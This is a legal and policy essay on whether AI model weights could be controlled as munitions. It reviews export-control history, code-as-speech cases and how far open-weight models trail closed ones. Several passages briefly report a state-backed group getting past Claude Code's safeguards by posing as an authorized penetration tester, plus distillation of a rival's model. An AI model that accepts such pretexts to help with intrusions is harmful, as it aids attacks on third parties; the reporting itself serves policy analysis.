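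AI developers would also be more exposed to lost exports than the surveyed space companies were. Foreign sales made up only 6 to 10.5 percent of those companies' revenue, and the US government supplied 55 percent of their domestic revenue. A developer that sells mainly to businesses and consumers around the world could lose a larger share of its income. The hiring problem would probably also be worse if foreign researchers make up as much of the AI workforce as Just Security suggests.

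The physical controls used for satellites would work poorly for model weights. A satellite is large and travels to a known launch site, so a monitor can accompany it, but someone can secretly copy a file of weights and send it anywhere. Satellites also have few buyers, so officials could review each sale, whereas a popular AI model has millions of users. But if State decided that API access was not a defense service, a developer could keep most of its foreign business, an option that companies selling whole satellites did not have.

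The security case is stronger for weights than for satellites in one respect. In 1998 Congress was worried about advice on a rocket, but it responded by controlling satellites down to their smallest parts. With a dangerous AI model, an adversary wants the weights themselves, so controlling them would target the threat more directly.

A mistake in listing model weights might also be easier to correct than the satellite listing was. Satellites stayed on the munitions list for so long partly because Congress had barred the President from removing them. If the State Department listed weights by its own rule, a later administration could remove them after giving Congress the required notice.

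## Encryption as a munition, and whether weights are protected speech

Encryption software came off the munitions list more easily than satellites did, because Congress had left the President free to move it. Several people who wanted to publish encryption programs sued the government in the 1990s. Their cases and later ones about 3D-printed guns are the best guide to whether the State Department could require a license to publish model weights.

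### Weak keys for foreign customers

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US Munitions List covered nearly all software that could keep information secret, except for a few uses such as cash machines and programs that only check a user's identity. Companies usually needed a State Department license to sell other encryption products abroad, and the NSA advised the department on these decisions.

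The most important exception for software companies covered programs with weak keys. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Under a 1992 arrangement with the industry, State quickly transferred mass-market programs to Commerce's control if they used certain ciphers with keys of 40 bits or fewer. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser after trying possible keys for eight days on about 120 workstations. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3 × 10^26 times as many.

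US companies could maintain a strong version of a product for Americans and a weak one for export, or sell the weak one to everybody. A foreign bank that wanted strong encryption had good reason to buy it from a foreign company. The weak keys also outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into using old "export-grade" keys, which exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

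One problem with the 40-bit limit, as with BIS's threshold of 10^26 training operations, was that it stayed fixed while computers improved.

### From State to Commerce, and then to open publication

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List. Encryption systems designed for military or intelligence use remain on the munitions list.

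After the transfer, companies still needed licenses to export strong encryption, and for two years Commerce let them export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The order also gave the Justice Department a say in encryption licenses. In it, Clinton declared that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for any information it might convey. Government lawyers needed that distinction because they were already defending the controls against First Amendment claims.

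Commerce removed most of the restrictions in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address, and they did not have to check who downloaded it. Later that year, Commerce extended this permission to object code compiled from such source code.

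By the late 1990s, US export controls were keeping little encryption out of foreign hands. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Online shopping had made strong encryption an ordinary commercial need, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. The internet also made the controls hard to enforce. After Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges.

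The lawsuits probably helped too, though it is hard to say how much, because the industry and Congress were pushing for the same change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented one of the plaintiffs, Daniel Bernstein, credits his case with changing the regulations. The timing is consistent with that claim, since an appeals court ruled for him in May 1999 and the White House announced the new policy that September.

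### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. State answered that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. State ruled that the disk was a defense article, because each program was in its own file and a user could easily compile it.

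Karn sued. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington, DC, refused to review the disk's designation, citing the Arms Export Control Act's bar on such review, but did consider the First Amendment claim. He assumed that source code was speech and upheld the control anyway, because the government was regulating what the disk could do and not the ideas on it. An appeals court returned the case to him after control of encryption exports moved to Commerce. The case ended after the 2000 reforms with no final ruling on the constitutional question.

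A foreigner with the book could have typed in the code in a few days, so State's distinction did little to stop the code from spreading abroad. It would do much more to stop the spread of weights, because printing 1 trillion weights as four-character codes, at 4,000 characters a page, would fill a million books of 1,000 pages each.

Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or his academic paper about it. A district judge held that both were speech.

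In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, agreed about the source code by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that people read the code even though it can also be turned into a working program. The panel held that the licensing rules, which Commerce administered by then, were an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for the whole process and did not provide for court review.

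The full Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion a few months later to rehear the case, so it has no legal force. Rozenshtein says the case then settled, while Mark and Scher say the government withdrew it. In fact, the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the district court dismissed Bernstein's remaining claims in 2003 because he no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

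The two accounts also disagree about what the Ninth Circuit decided on object code, which matters because weights, like object code, are hard for people to read. The panel expressly left open whether object code was protected, since Bernstein had asked only about source code. Rozenshtein is more accurate on this point than Mark and Scher, who say the court found that object code was not protected.

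The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but needed a license to post the programs. He lost in the district court, which considered source code mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and that the code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The case went back to the district court because Commerce had changed its rules, and no court decided whether the old ones were constitutional.

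Of the three cases, therefore, only *Junger* left a binding appellate precedent, and it applies to federal courts in just four states. Other courts have used its reasoning but have not always ruled for the person who published the code. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

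### Printable guns

Most of the encryption plaintiffs asked the government before publishing, but Defense Distributed, a Texas company, did not. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days, the State Department told the company to take the files down because they might be technical data under the ITAR, but users had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The department then took almost two years to rule that they were technical data.

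Defense Distributed v. Department of State is the closest precedent for open weights under munitions rules, because the company had posted its gun-design files on a public website for free download, but the case settled little. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one not to block State's action while the lawsuit continued. The majority found that the possible harm to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss of its rights, and did not decide whether the files were speech. In dissent, Judge Edith Jones argued that State was imposing a prior restraint on speech inside the United States.

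The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. He later set aside the State Department's change to the munitions list, partly because the department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice. In 2020 the department moved most ordinary firearms to Commerce, and the Ninth Circuit allowed the transfer, holding that the bar on judicial review applies to removals from the munitions list as well as additions.

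Commerce usually exempts published information from export control, but when it took over, it made an exception for files that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun. Those files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS left published weights out of ECCN 4E091, but the gun-file exception suggests that it could write a different rule for them without involving the State Department.

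New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, and in November the state made it a crime to distribute printable-gun files to unlicensed people there. The company switched to mailing the files on USB drives. It later resumed online distribution, screening visitors and refusing anyone outside the United States.

*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) explains why the Third Circuit dismissed the company's challenge to these measures in February 2026. The First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The complaint grouped text files about gun laws with technical design files, without identifying which technical files were ready to print. The district court had given the company a chance to add details, but the company declined. The ruling therefore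 leaves open whether a better-drafted complaint about some of the same files could succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as a partial gain for technology companies, because the court accepted that sufficiently expressive code can be speech.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third Circuit departed from *Junger* by considering function too early. In *Junger*, the court first accepted that the code was speech and then asked whether its function justified regulation. The Third Circuit requires a plaintiff to show some expressive use before the First Amendment applies. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported on September 25 that the Supreme Court had directed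 New Jersey to respond. If the justices take the case, their decision could determine which of these tests a developer of open weights would face.

### The argument that weights are not expression

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not protected speech because people do not use them to communicate with each other. He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot read meaning in the weights, which are a list of numbers used mainly to make a computer do something.

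Rozenshtein also rejects the idea that anything that conveys information is speech. The law professor Orin Kerr made this point against *Junger* with the example of a padlock. Taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works, but handing someone a padlock is not usually speech. By the same reasoning, a model's weights are not a message just because researchers can learn a great deal from them.

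Rozenshtein considers the objection that raw seismograph readings are just as unreadable as weights, yet the First Amendment may protect scientific data. He answers that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe the world. That is true of most downloads, but less so when a laboratory publishes weights so that others can check its findings.

In the 2024 Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein apply the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone intended to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it. An automated process produces the weights, so nobody writes them, and nobody can read them directly. The article also treats a general-purpose model as a tool for expression. The First Amendment gives such tools some protection,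 but less than it gives speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, but not its weights. People write the algorithms in a readable programming language, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, while nobody discusses the weights number by number. They compare the model to a skyscraper, whose plans can express an architect's ideas without giving the elevator shafts constitutional protection. They add that courts might protect a company's commercial algorithms less than Bernstein's academic work.

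### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the best case for protecting weights as speech. Unlike Mark and Scher, Paradis gives weights more protection than algorithms. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have often allowed the government to restrict instructions, such as those for making drugs or evading taxes. Weights are data, and in a language model they encode a large body of human writing, which is the clearest kind of speech.

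Developers also choose which texts to train on and how much each source should count, which Paradis compares to the work of an editor. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it on a huge scale.

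Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights. People cannot read the pits on a compact disc or the numbers in a digital photograph either, but the First Amendment protects the music and the picture. It also protects instrumental music, even though a melody has no literal meaning.

| | Algorithms and training code | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected | Probably not protected | Protected as the user's speech |
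| Lawfare | More expressive than weights, but courts have upheld limits on source code | Almost never anyone's expression | Generally not protected |
| Paradis | Usually instructions, with weaker protection | Pure speech, with the strongest protection | Left open |

The comparison with a compact disc is weakened by a difference in output. A player reproduces the recording that the musician made, whereas a model produces answers that its developer never saw and might disagree with. Paradis acknowledges that weights compress their sources far more than a recording does and do not usually convey separate ideas, but argues that neither fact is decisive under existing law.

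The point about editing is harder to answer. If State listed only models trained on certain political writing, a court would very probably treat that as censorship, whether or not it considered weights to be speech. But an entry based on how well a model breaks into computer networks would apply equally to a conservative model and a liberal one. The government could defend it as a control on function, just as it defended the encryption rules.

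Whether weights count as data or instructions probably won't decide whether they are protected speech either. Defense Distributed called its files "mere information stores" because they do nothing until someone loads them into other software and a printer. Weights likewise need a separate program to run them. The Third Circuit still asked how people used the gun files, and it would probably ask the same about weights. A laboratory that published a model with papers inviting other scientists to study it would have a stronger answer than a company that simply offered a useful product.

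### Publishing weights

If a court decided that weights were not speech at all, the State Department could require a license to publish them without raising a First Amendment problem with the weights themselves. If they were even partly speech, the license requirement would probably be a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A *classic* prior restraint forbids a publication outright, and courts almost never allow one. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not meet a very demanding standard. In the version Mark and Scher use, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. An *administrative* prior restraint is a licensing system, which can be lawful if it has four safeguards:

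- clear standards for granting or refusing a license
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify refusal

The present ITAR process would do badly on all four. If the entry had a measurable threshold, a developer could tell clearly whether it needed a license, but State can refuse one whenever it thinks refusal is advisable for national security or foreign policy. State can also be slow, as the gun-file ruling shows. State maintains that courts cannot review its decisions, and the applicant has to make the case for approval.

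Mark and Scher say the safeguards are unnecessary if a licensing system is *content-neutral*, meaning that it does not depend on the topic or viewpoint of the speech. This slightly understates what the government must do. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court relaxed the requirements for content-neutral permits but still expected adequate standards and effective court review. The State Department would have trouble meeting either requirement.

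Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice even for an official who agrees with Rozenshtein. A deadline and a right to go to court would burden the government relatively little, and without them a single adverse ruling about weights could invalidate the whole system.

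A system built this way might give State 30 days to decide on the San Francisco developer's request to publish. If State refused, it would have to explain to a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, what the model could do and why publication would be dangerous. State could write deadlines and standards into its own regulations, but a reliable right to judicial review would probably need an act of Congress.

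A court would also ask whether the restriction was justified. It would apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a content-neutral restriction, requiring an important government interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. It would apply *strict scrutiny* to a restriction based on content, requiring a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Preventing serious cyberattacks or biological weapons would satisfy the first part of either test. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for weights, accepts that national security laws sometimes survive it.

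The government would find it harder to show that the restriction was narrow enough, because a ban on public posting would also affect Americans. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this rarely matters, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. But someone who needs to keep medical records off those servers, or to study a model's internal workings, may have no substitute for the weights.

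State could reply that the developer may still give the weights to US persons. Defense Distributed's screened website shows roughly how that might work, though a single recipient could make the file available worldwide. A court would have to decide whether such restricted publication was an adequate alternative.

### Sending weights to a foreign buyer

A private sale gives the developer a much weaker First Amendment claim. If the State Department refuses a license to send the weights to a company in Seoul, Americans can still get them, and the developer can still speak freely about the model in public. The buyer could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under it.

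Courts have upheld export controls in similar cases. Mark and Scher describe an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. He argued that code was speech, but in 2008 a federal judge in Arizona let the prosecution go ahead. Courts have also set some limits. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial for Edler Industries, a California company convicted of giving a French firm technical help with missile parts after the State Department had refused a license. The court read the law as covering only technical data that relate significantly and directly to items on the munitions list, and required that the exporter know, or have reason to know, of the prohibited use.

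That limit would help a developer accused of exporting a general-purpose model as technical data for someone else's weapon, but it would not help much if the munitions list named the weights themselves.

### Explaining how to train a model

The developer's First Amendment claim is strongest when the developer wants to publish a paper on how it trained the model. Rozenshtein argues against a general right to distribute weights but excludes academic research and readable source code from that argument. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect research in universities and probably, though perhaps less strongly, in companies. They would treat a government order not to publish such research as a classic prior restraint.

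The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, found a similar problem in the ITAR in 1978, long before Bernstein sued. It concluded that requiring a license to publish privately developed cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint because the rules lacked clear standards and proper safeguards.

The government's main precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could end everyone's life, and with it their freedom of speech. A newspaper then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court reviewed the decision. Writing in 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that the decision would extend to AI research, because the government had direct evidence of what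 a hydrogen bomb could do, while nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

The government would have better evidence now, including the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability. But those tests measured a finished model. Someone who read a paper on a more efficient training method would still need data, engineers and a great many chips to build a model capable of a cyberattack, so it is hard to call the damage from publishing the paper direct or immediate.

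Private instruction is different from a published paper. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in resolving disputes peacefully. The case shows that the First Amendment does not always protect teaching a foreign organization that the government considers dangerous, although a foreign AI laboratory is not a terrorist group. The ITAR can also apply to teaching inside the United States. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison after giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 2011 did not base its decision on the First Amendment.

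An ITAR listing for weights would normally also cover unpublished training methods, which have a stronger claim to protection as speech than the weights do. State could reduce the risk of restricting protected speech by naming only the weights, as BIS did in 4E091, and expressly excluding research papers and training code.

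## Arguments for and against treating weights as munitions

If the State Department named only unpublished weights and left research papers alone, a munitions entry might survive a First Amendment challenge. Whether it would be good policy depends on four claims:

- Some models give a military or intelligence service a critical advantage.
- Anyone who gets the weights gets that advantage.
- Commerce's controls are too weak, or too easy to withdraw, to keep the weights from adversaries.
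- Munitions rules would keep the weights from adversaries.

Few people have defended all four claims in public. The closest to a proposal is a blog post from Forgepoint, a venture-capital firm with military ties. Park and Shih (2026) report in *Margin of Safety #51* that a managing director at the firm said Claude Mythos had "ITAR written all over it" when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. They take the remark seriously but do not recommend a listing, and they suspect Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. Government testers and other analysts offer better evidence for the individual claims, usually without mentioning the munitions list.

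### Whether a general model gives a critical advantage

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra showed that general-purpose models can break unaided into a simulated network with strong security but no active defenders. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-backed group used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies in 2025. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group evidently found a commercial model useful, but this doesn't show that the model met the higher standard of being "critical".

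As one reason for doubt, Park and Shih cite a finding by AISLE, an AI security startup, that small existing models could recover many of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found when someone pointed them at the relevant code. But in a large program, finding the relevant code is much of the work. A new model can also do things its predecessors cannot. In the institute's tests, both Astra models broke into a network that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got into.

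Another objection is that almost nobody uses these models for military purposes. Most customers want help with code, documents or research, and even the hacking skills have a peaceful use. Cody notes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and repairing software flaws, had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the June shutdown. He concludes that the same technology serves both attack and defense. This is a good reason to expect a listing to burden all the civilian uses to stop a few hostile ones. But the hostile uses can still be important, and State has already listed large underwater drones despite their civilian buyers.

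### How far open-weight models trail

One argument against treating weights as munitions is that the advantage they provide is hard to call critical if an adversary can download an equally capable model. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A US listing therefore could not take them off the market.

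AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched open models with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it performed like a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

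Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds a similar delay in general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also finds that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The difference looks much larger on the hardest attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The testers turned off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

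| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in exploiting 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Both sets of results can be right, because when closed models improve quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and Cody gives the same rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April. By that measure Kimi K3 was only about three months behind, though ten attempts are too few for a close comparison.

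Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could afford many more tries with the cheaper models, but repetition helps only with tasks that a model sometimes gets right.

The size of the gap is in dispute. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that test results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

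If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, State's usual pace may be too slow. It left eight months between publishing its 2025 revisions and putting them into effect. By then, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the one that prompted the rule. Supporters could answer that an entry already in force would cover each new model from its first day, and that even a short lead is valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. State would have to keep raising the threshold to preserve that lead without restricting models that open ones have already matched.

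The supply of open models also depends on China. Tech Policy Press points out that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and according to the Sinica Podcast, Chinese regulators have discussed limits on transferring weights overseas. If Beijing did stop publication, the models already published would remain available but fall further behind each month, which would strengthen the case for listing American weights.

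Washington could also try to restrict the Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that officials have suggested they might do so in retaliation for alleged copying of American models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions an option, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned against broad limits. Such measures might stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but they could not remove a copy from a foreign intelligence agency's computers.

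### Learning from a model without its weights

An adversary with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but the group that used Claude Code in 2025 got past them without the weights. According to Cody, it posed as a cybersecurity company doing authorized tests. A munitions listing would have affected the group only if the State Department treated ordinary access to the model as a defense service, and even then the group could have lied about its nationality too.

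A rival laboratory can also distill a model by training its own model on the first one's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had to work quickly, because the public could use Fable for only three days in June and then not again until July 1.

For a listing, it matters whether distillation passes on the dangerous skills. Park and Shih think it does, at least in part, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability as understanding and repairing it. A laboratory that copies a model's coding skill should therefore get some of its hacking skill too. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may not have picked up those skills. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn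 from. That would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on exploits.

The test results fit The Decoder's explanation better, but one model is weak evidence. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, or may not have distilled Fable. If the explanation is right, filters on the public service already keep the most dangerous skills from distillers, and controlling the weights would protect most of what remains. If Park and Shih are right, distillers could still copy the advantage from the model's answers unless the listing also covered API access, in which case the developer would lose most of its foreign customers.

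Park and Shih would rather repair likely targets before a powerful model becomes widely available, so that the attacks are less useful. They doubted that Glasswing was broad enough. Its named partners were mostly business-software, cloud and networking companies, whereas power grids, railways and hospitals often run older software that fewer people maintain.

### Whether Commerce's controls are too weak

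Supporters of a munitions listing can point out that BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091 and eventually deleted it, and that the license requirement for Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. But these were decisions by officials, not failures of the Commerce system. In June, Commerce took two models offline worldwide within hours. An administration that did not want to control weights could also weaken a munitions listing by granting licenses freely.

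A better argument for treating weights as munitions is that the controls would have a firmer legal basis. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes the June order as legally shaky, because it was unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export. State has much clearer authority to put an item on the munitions list, and the courts can do little to overturn its decision. Congress could fix the weakness more directly by giving Commerce clear authority over remote access, as the House voted to do in January.

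### Whether a listing would stop the transfer

A license requirement works when a company wants to transfer something and must get permission first. American developers of closed-weight models already have commercial reasons to keep their weights from Chinese competitors. Listing weights as munitions would therefore have the most effect where a developer's interests differ from the government's, such as when the developer wants to publish its weights, install them in a foreign data center or hire someone officials distrust.

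Moving weights to the Munitions List would do little to prevent theft, since spies would not apply for export licenses. Cody argues that controlling software in this way is unfeasible because a model is a file that can cross a border in seconds, whereas chips are heavy and come from a few factories. He also cites the failed controls on encryption. His conclusion is too broad for closed weights, which foreign programmers cannot recreate from published mathematics as they could encryption. A developer can also limit how many copies of the weights exist.

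Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Unpublished weights on a developer's own servers seem to be one such chokepoint. But guarding them takes good computer security, which the ITAR do not require for unclassified data.

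A ban on publishing listed weights would also have drawbacks. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and startups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. This is a strong objection to a low threshold for listing, but a weaker one to an entry that covers only models well ahead of anything already published, because American developers could still release models as good as the Chinese ones.

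Writing such an entry would be difficult. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software". Cody recounts that the definition also covered legitimate tools for testing a network's defenses, and that protests from security researchers and industry led Commerce to withdraw its proposed rule. An entry based on hacking ability could also cover legitimate tools, because a model that is good at attacking networks can be used to test their defenses.

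SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, explains that the Wassenaar munitions list already has categories for software and technology. Allied governments could use these categories if they wanted to join the United States in treating weights as munitions. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so a joint listing would be hard to achieve.

### Foreign staff and customers

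*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives the fullest account of the harm that restrictions on American models might cause. It addresses the June order, but most of its argument would apply more strongly to a permanent listing.

Opponents are mainly concerned about trust. A foreign company that has lost access to an AI service overnight has a reason to choose a model that no government can switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as available without borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Foreign satellite makers have won sales with a similar promise by offering "ITAR-free" products.

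Some of their other evidence is weaker. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so only its timing or marketing could have been a response. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser may be right that earlier chip controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away, but the usage figures cannot establish it.

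Opponents of a listing say that up to 70 percent of technical employees at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would keep most engineers from accessing their own company's models. But US citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons, wherever they were born. If half of that 70 percent fell into those groups, a listing would affect 35 percent of the technical staff. That would still be a serious loss, and some of those people might take their skills to a foreign competitor.

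### Licenses as political leverage

An official who can refuse a company a license can also use that power to influence the company on other matters. The Trump administration has openly discussed export controls as a way to influence AI companies.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is responsible for relations with AI laboratories as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. When an interviewer asked him in October 2026 whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption, which were munitions controls until 1996, and limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes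 his position as a vow to use a range of executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government.

Michael cited the June order as proof that the administration would act. Like David Sacks, he said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model, and he added that the company was under export controls within two hours. An unnamed senior official gave a similar explanation at the time, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

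These explanations combine the danger of the model with the behavior of the company. A regulator can reasonably be stricter with a careless operator, and if a developer did refuse to fix a dangerous flaw, the government would need some way to compel it. But "cooperation" can also mean agreeing to things unrelated to the flaw. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Rasser recounts that during that dispute Michael called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex."

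A munitions listing would be fairer than the June letter in one respect, because a published entry would cover every model that met its terms, whoever made it. Cody complains that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities. But licensing would later give officials leverage over laboratories. Officials could refuse or revoke a license on broad foreign-policy grounds, so a laboratory with 250 foreign researchers awaiting approval would have good reason to please them. Delays alone could do a lot of damage, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a delay was political.

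Developers already face pressure without a listing. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's framework for reviewing new models a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A munitions entry would put the basic rule in writing, but it would add to the government's power without necessarily replacing the informal system.

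### The alternatives

The quickest formal alternative is a temporary entry in Commerce's 0Y521 series, as Mayer Brown suggested. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so the entry for weights would be 0D521 if BIS treated them as software or 0E521 if it treated them as technology. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, BIS can list an item there if it gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign-policy reasons. An entry normally lasts one year, and BIS can usually extend it twice. BIS used the series in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite imagery.

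The time limit suits a technology whose lead may last only months. BIS would still have to define a dangerous model, however.

A permanent Commerce entry could improve on 4E091. It could set its threshold by hacking or weapons-related ability instead of training computation, restore the security conditions for storing weights, and keep the exemption for permanent foreign employees. It would restrict much the same transfers as a munitions listing while letting a developer keep most of its staff. It would also be easy to remove, as 4E091 was.

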